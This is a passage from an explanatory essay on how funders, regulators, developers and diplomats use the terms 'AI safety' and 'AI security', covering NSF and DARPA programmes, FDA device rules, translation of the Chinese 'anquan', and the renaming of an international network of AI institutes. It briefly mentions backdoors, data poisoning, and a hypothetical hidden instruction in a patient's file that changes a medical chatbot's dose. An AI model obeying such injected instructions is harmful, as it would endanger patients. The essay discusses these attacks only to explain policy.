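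Even so, dividing the work leaves gaps. Moayeri and colleagues' results suggest that training a car to cope with tape might make it worse at coping with snow, but neither proposal would naturally include a study of that trade-off. NSF also wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. Such a method might find an attacker's backdoor too, but a sensible applicant would have said little about that.

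NSF doesn't publish the proposals it rejects, so outsiders can't count the projects this rule kept out. The first 11 projects that NSF funded, for $10.9 million, suggest that applicants could work with it. One project, at the University of Virginia, has "adversarial scenarios" in its title, but it uses rare, realistic traffic situations to find faults in self-driving software. The rule allowed adversarial methods like this as long as the project wasn't defending against real attackers.

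So the NSF programme is weak evidence that confusing the terms does harm, because NSF said exactly what it meant. DARPA did mix the words. It called the altered stop sign an "acute safety challenge" in 2019, and DARPA (2021) again described attacks on models as a "safety challenge". This probably misled very few applicants, because the call, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, was for research on robustness "to adversarial attacks".

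### What funders have done since

In February 2025, the researchers in NSF's programme met others from outside it at the University of Pennsylvania. The discussions were meant "to broaden the scope" of the programme, according to *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center.

Participants in the workshop, which Rajeev Alur organised, did bring attackers back into the discussion of safety. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), sorts their definitions of safety into three kinds. The first concerns the state of the system, such as a car that never exceeds the speed limit. The second concerns people, who may see a system as unsafe if it can't explain its behaviour. The third is "safety with respect to adversaries", and one of the four working groups dealt only with attacks and defences, including prompt injection and data poisoning.

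The participants also warned that designers who exaggerate the worst attack they might face may build a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard whenever a sign looks odd may resist a vandal who puts tape on signs, but the driver behind might not stop in time.

Some recent funding still treats AI security separately from AI safety. In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for SABER, a project to find out how vulnerable military AI is to enemy attack, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). Applicants asked whether testers could attack the software around a model as well as the model itself. DARPA answered in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that they could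 if the purpose was to affect the AI. Breaking into the same computer just to copy a personnel file would presumably not count. NSF also treated security as a separate subject when it provided $250,000 for a National Academies workshop on what NSF's *EAGER* calls the "emerging discipline of AI security".

Other awards, from both NSF and DARPA, cover safety and security together. CPS-VO's *CAREER* describes an NSF-funded project on self-driving cars that aims to protect "users from systems and systems from attack". Another NSF award funds defences against failures that arise from small changes in the data and failures that adversaries make worse. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes DARPA-funded work on testing whether language models behave consistently, adapt to new situations and resist attacks.

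### Medical devices

American rules on medical devices are a better example of what can go wrong when people assume that safety covers attacks. The quality rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required manufacturers to manage risks. But according to Qi and colleagues, the FDA had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress required it by law in 2022.

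An insulin pump shows how a safety analysis can miss an attack. The manufacturer lists the ways the pump could deliver too much insulin, such as a jammed motor or a nurse typing 50 instead of 5. Engineers estimate how likely each fault is and add alarms or limits. If the pump also accepts commands by radio, a stranger with the right equipment could order an overdose. The word "risk" covers that overdose too, and it would harm the patient just as much, but an engineer who is thinking about jammed motors may not consider who else can send the pump a command.

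A rule can be broad enough to cover attacks without requiring anyone to look for them. If the rule mentions cybersecurity, a reviewer can ask how a pump checks where a command came from, and the manufacturer must have an answer.

The word "safety" may not have caused the omission, though. The FDA's quality rules date from the 1990s, when few medical devices were connected to a network, so people might have overlooked hackers whatever the rules were called. The delay between 2014 and 2022 doesn't show continuing confusion about words either. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, which is probably one reason Congress acted.

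Legislators could make the same mistake with AI. Qi and colleagues imagine academics campaigning for "AI safety" regulation and assuming the term covers attacks. Policymakers who usually separate safety from security might then write rules only for accidents. A company might have to measure how often its medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, but not whether a hidden instruction in a patient's file could change the dose. Legislators can avoid this fairly easily by naming the attacks they want companies to consider, as the EU's code of practice does when it gives security its own commitments.

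### What the Llama 2 word count can show

Qi and colleagues suspected a similar omission in developers' reports on their models. They found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, a family of language models. They argue that such reports marginalised security and seldom systematically discussed a model's vulnerability to attackers.

The count shows which word Meta's researchers preferred, but not which tests they ran, since a company could repeatedly promise "robust security" without describing any attacks. Meta also let people download Llama 2, so its researchers had little reason to write about protecting the model's weights from theft, a topic that would have raised the count for "security".

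To find out whether a developer has neglected attackers, a reader has to look at what the testers did, including the kinds of attacker they imitated, how many attempts they made and how often they succeeded. If testers made only ten attempts with public jailbreaks, the results are little evidence of how the system would withstand a determined attacker, whether the developer calls the work safety or security.

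Repeating the count on a 2026 system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, could be even more misleading. A search for "security" also finds "cybersecurity", and developers now test how good their models are at hacking. A card could contain the word hundreds of times because the model is good at hacking, but almost nothing about protecting the model itself. The 2023 figures are best read as a record of one report's vocabulary.

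### One word for both in Chinese and Russian

The Center for AI Policy describes English as one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. Chinese "anquan" and Russian "bezopasnost" each mean both, and German "Sicherheit" and Spanish "seguridad" are similar.

Chinese speakers can still distinguish safety from security by adding a word. Engineers say "gongneng anquan" for functional safety, which concerns equipment failure, and "xinxi anquan" for information security. But when a text uses "anquan" alone, a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

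This kind of ambiguity mattered in nuclear diplomacy. Qi and colleagues draw on research by their co-author Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The United States often found nuclear weapons safety techniques easier to share than security techniques. Showing another country how to stop a dropped warhead from exploding makes everyone safer and reveals little, but explaining how guards and alarms protect a weapons store could help someone break into an American one. American officials therefore had to make clear which kind of help they were discussing, but their Russian and Chinese counterparts used one word for both.

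The division wasn't absolute. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Lin and colleagues' test of intent would class such a lock as a security measure, yet RAND cites it as a case in which the United States made a rival safer in its own interest. How much the information revealed probably mattered more than whether anyone called it safety or security. Advising another country to put locks on its weapons reveals much less than giving it a wiring diagram.

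RAND applies this history to talks with China about AI. The United States might want Chinese AI to be safer, but it wouldn't want to make it more capable. RAND therefore suggests that the two countries may do better to discuss risk management procedures or incident reporting than technical matters. This is sensible, although incident reports can contain sensitive information too. A useful account of the break-in at Hugging Face has to explain how the agents got in, and another attacker might be able to use the same route.

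Negotiators could also misunderstand what they had agreed to. Qi and colleagues warn that the United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety", meaning to include security, and surprise countries that had kept the two separate in other negotiations. Suppose an agreement required both sides to report every "AI safety incident" within 48 hours, and the Chinese text used "anquan". If a thief copied an American company's model weights, Chinese officials could reasonably expect a report. American officials who understood "safety" in the narrow sense might think they didn't owe one. They would also have a good reason to prefer that reading, because the report might reveal how the thief got in.

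A short list of examples in the agreement would prevent most of this trouble, but clear terms can't make governments cooperate. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago. The two governments agreed well enough on what nuclear security meant to set up the centre, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on the subject. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together at the centre to keep unofficial talks going.

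### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's main document on AI risks has "safety" in its English title and comes from a committee on cybersecurity. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity published the first version in September 2024 (DLA Piper, *China releases AI safety governance framework*, 2024), and the second appeared a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the committee China's most influential standards body for AI.

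The English title is official, not a foreign translator's mistake. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says that the second version was originally available in Chinese and English. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that China's internet regulator attached the bilingual text to its announcement.

The framework uses "safety" broadly. The first version covers unreliable outputs and bias, as well as adversarial examples, poisoned training data, and model theft and tampering. Sheehan and Singer find growing concern in the second version about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. A reader who took "safety" to mean only accidents would miss much of what the framework covers. The framework even includes thefts that harm nobody outside the company, which the International AI Safety Report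 puts under security.

Other organisations describe the same document differently. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* replaces "safety" with "security" in the title. CADE's text begins with "ChatGPT said:", so a chatbot probably wrote it and may have chosen the word "security". Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* keeps "safety" but files the document under cybersecurity regulation. Someone searching a database for Chinese rules on AI safety could easily miss the framework, or count it twice under two names.

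A single translated title can use both "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word "anquan". In 2025 China issued a national standard for services that use generative AI. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), gives the full title as "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". The Chinese title has "anquan" in both places, and the translation is reasonable because "wangluo anquan", literally "network anquan", is the usual Chinese term for cybersecurity. But someone who reads only the English might think the Chinese officials were contrasting two ideas. A foreign company would do better to judge the standard by its requirements than by its title, although CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are.

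### An international network drops "safety"

Governments can also avoid both "safety" and "security". In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to cooperate on testing advanced AI. In its mission statement (2024), the network said it intended to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its name changed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

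The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with AI. It also called public trust vital to the adoption of AI, and Narayan, the British minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". These reasons explain why the new name mentions measurement, but not why the members dropped "safety". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) focused on the omission.

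Britain and the United States, two of the most prominent members, had both taken "safety" out of their institutes' names that year, so the old name no longer fitted them. It would have been awkward for an AI Security Institute to coordinate a network of AI Safety Institutes. The Trump administration's dislike of the word may have mattered too, though the press release doesn't mention it.

The new name has the practical advantage of describing a method the members share. They can test how much information a chatbot can provide about dangerous chemicals without first agreeing whether they are more worried about terrorists or careless students. Translators will also have less trouble with "measurement" than with "safety". But the name doesn't identify what the members are measuring or why, so it would also fit a network that had nothing to do with safety or security.

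There is little sign so far that the renaming changed what the members do. According to the press release, they had been exchanging knowledge about testing since the network began. They later met in Seoul to continue working on good practice in evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, which reported on that meeting, gave the network's new name and added "formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes".
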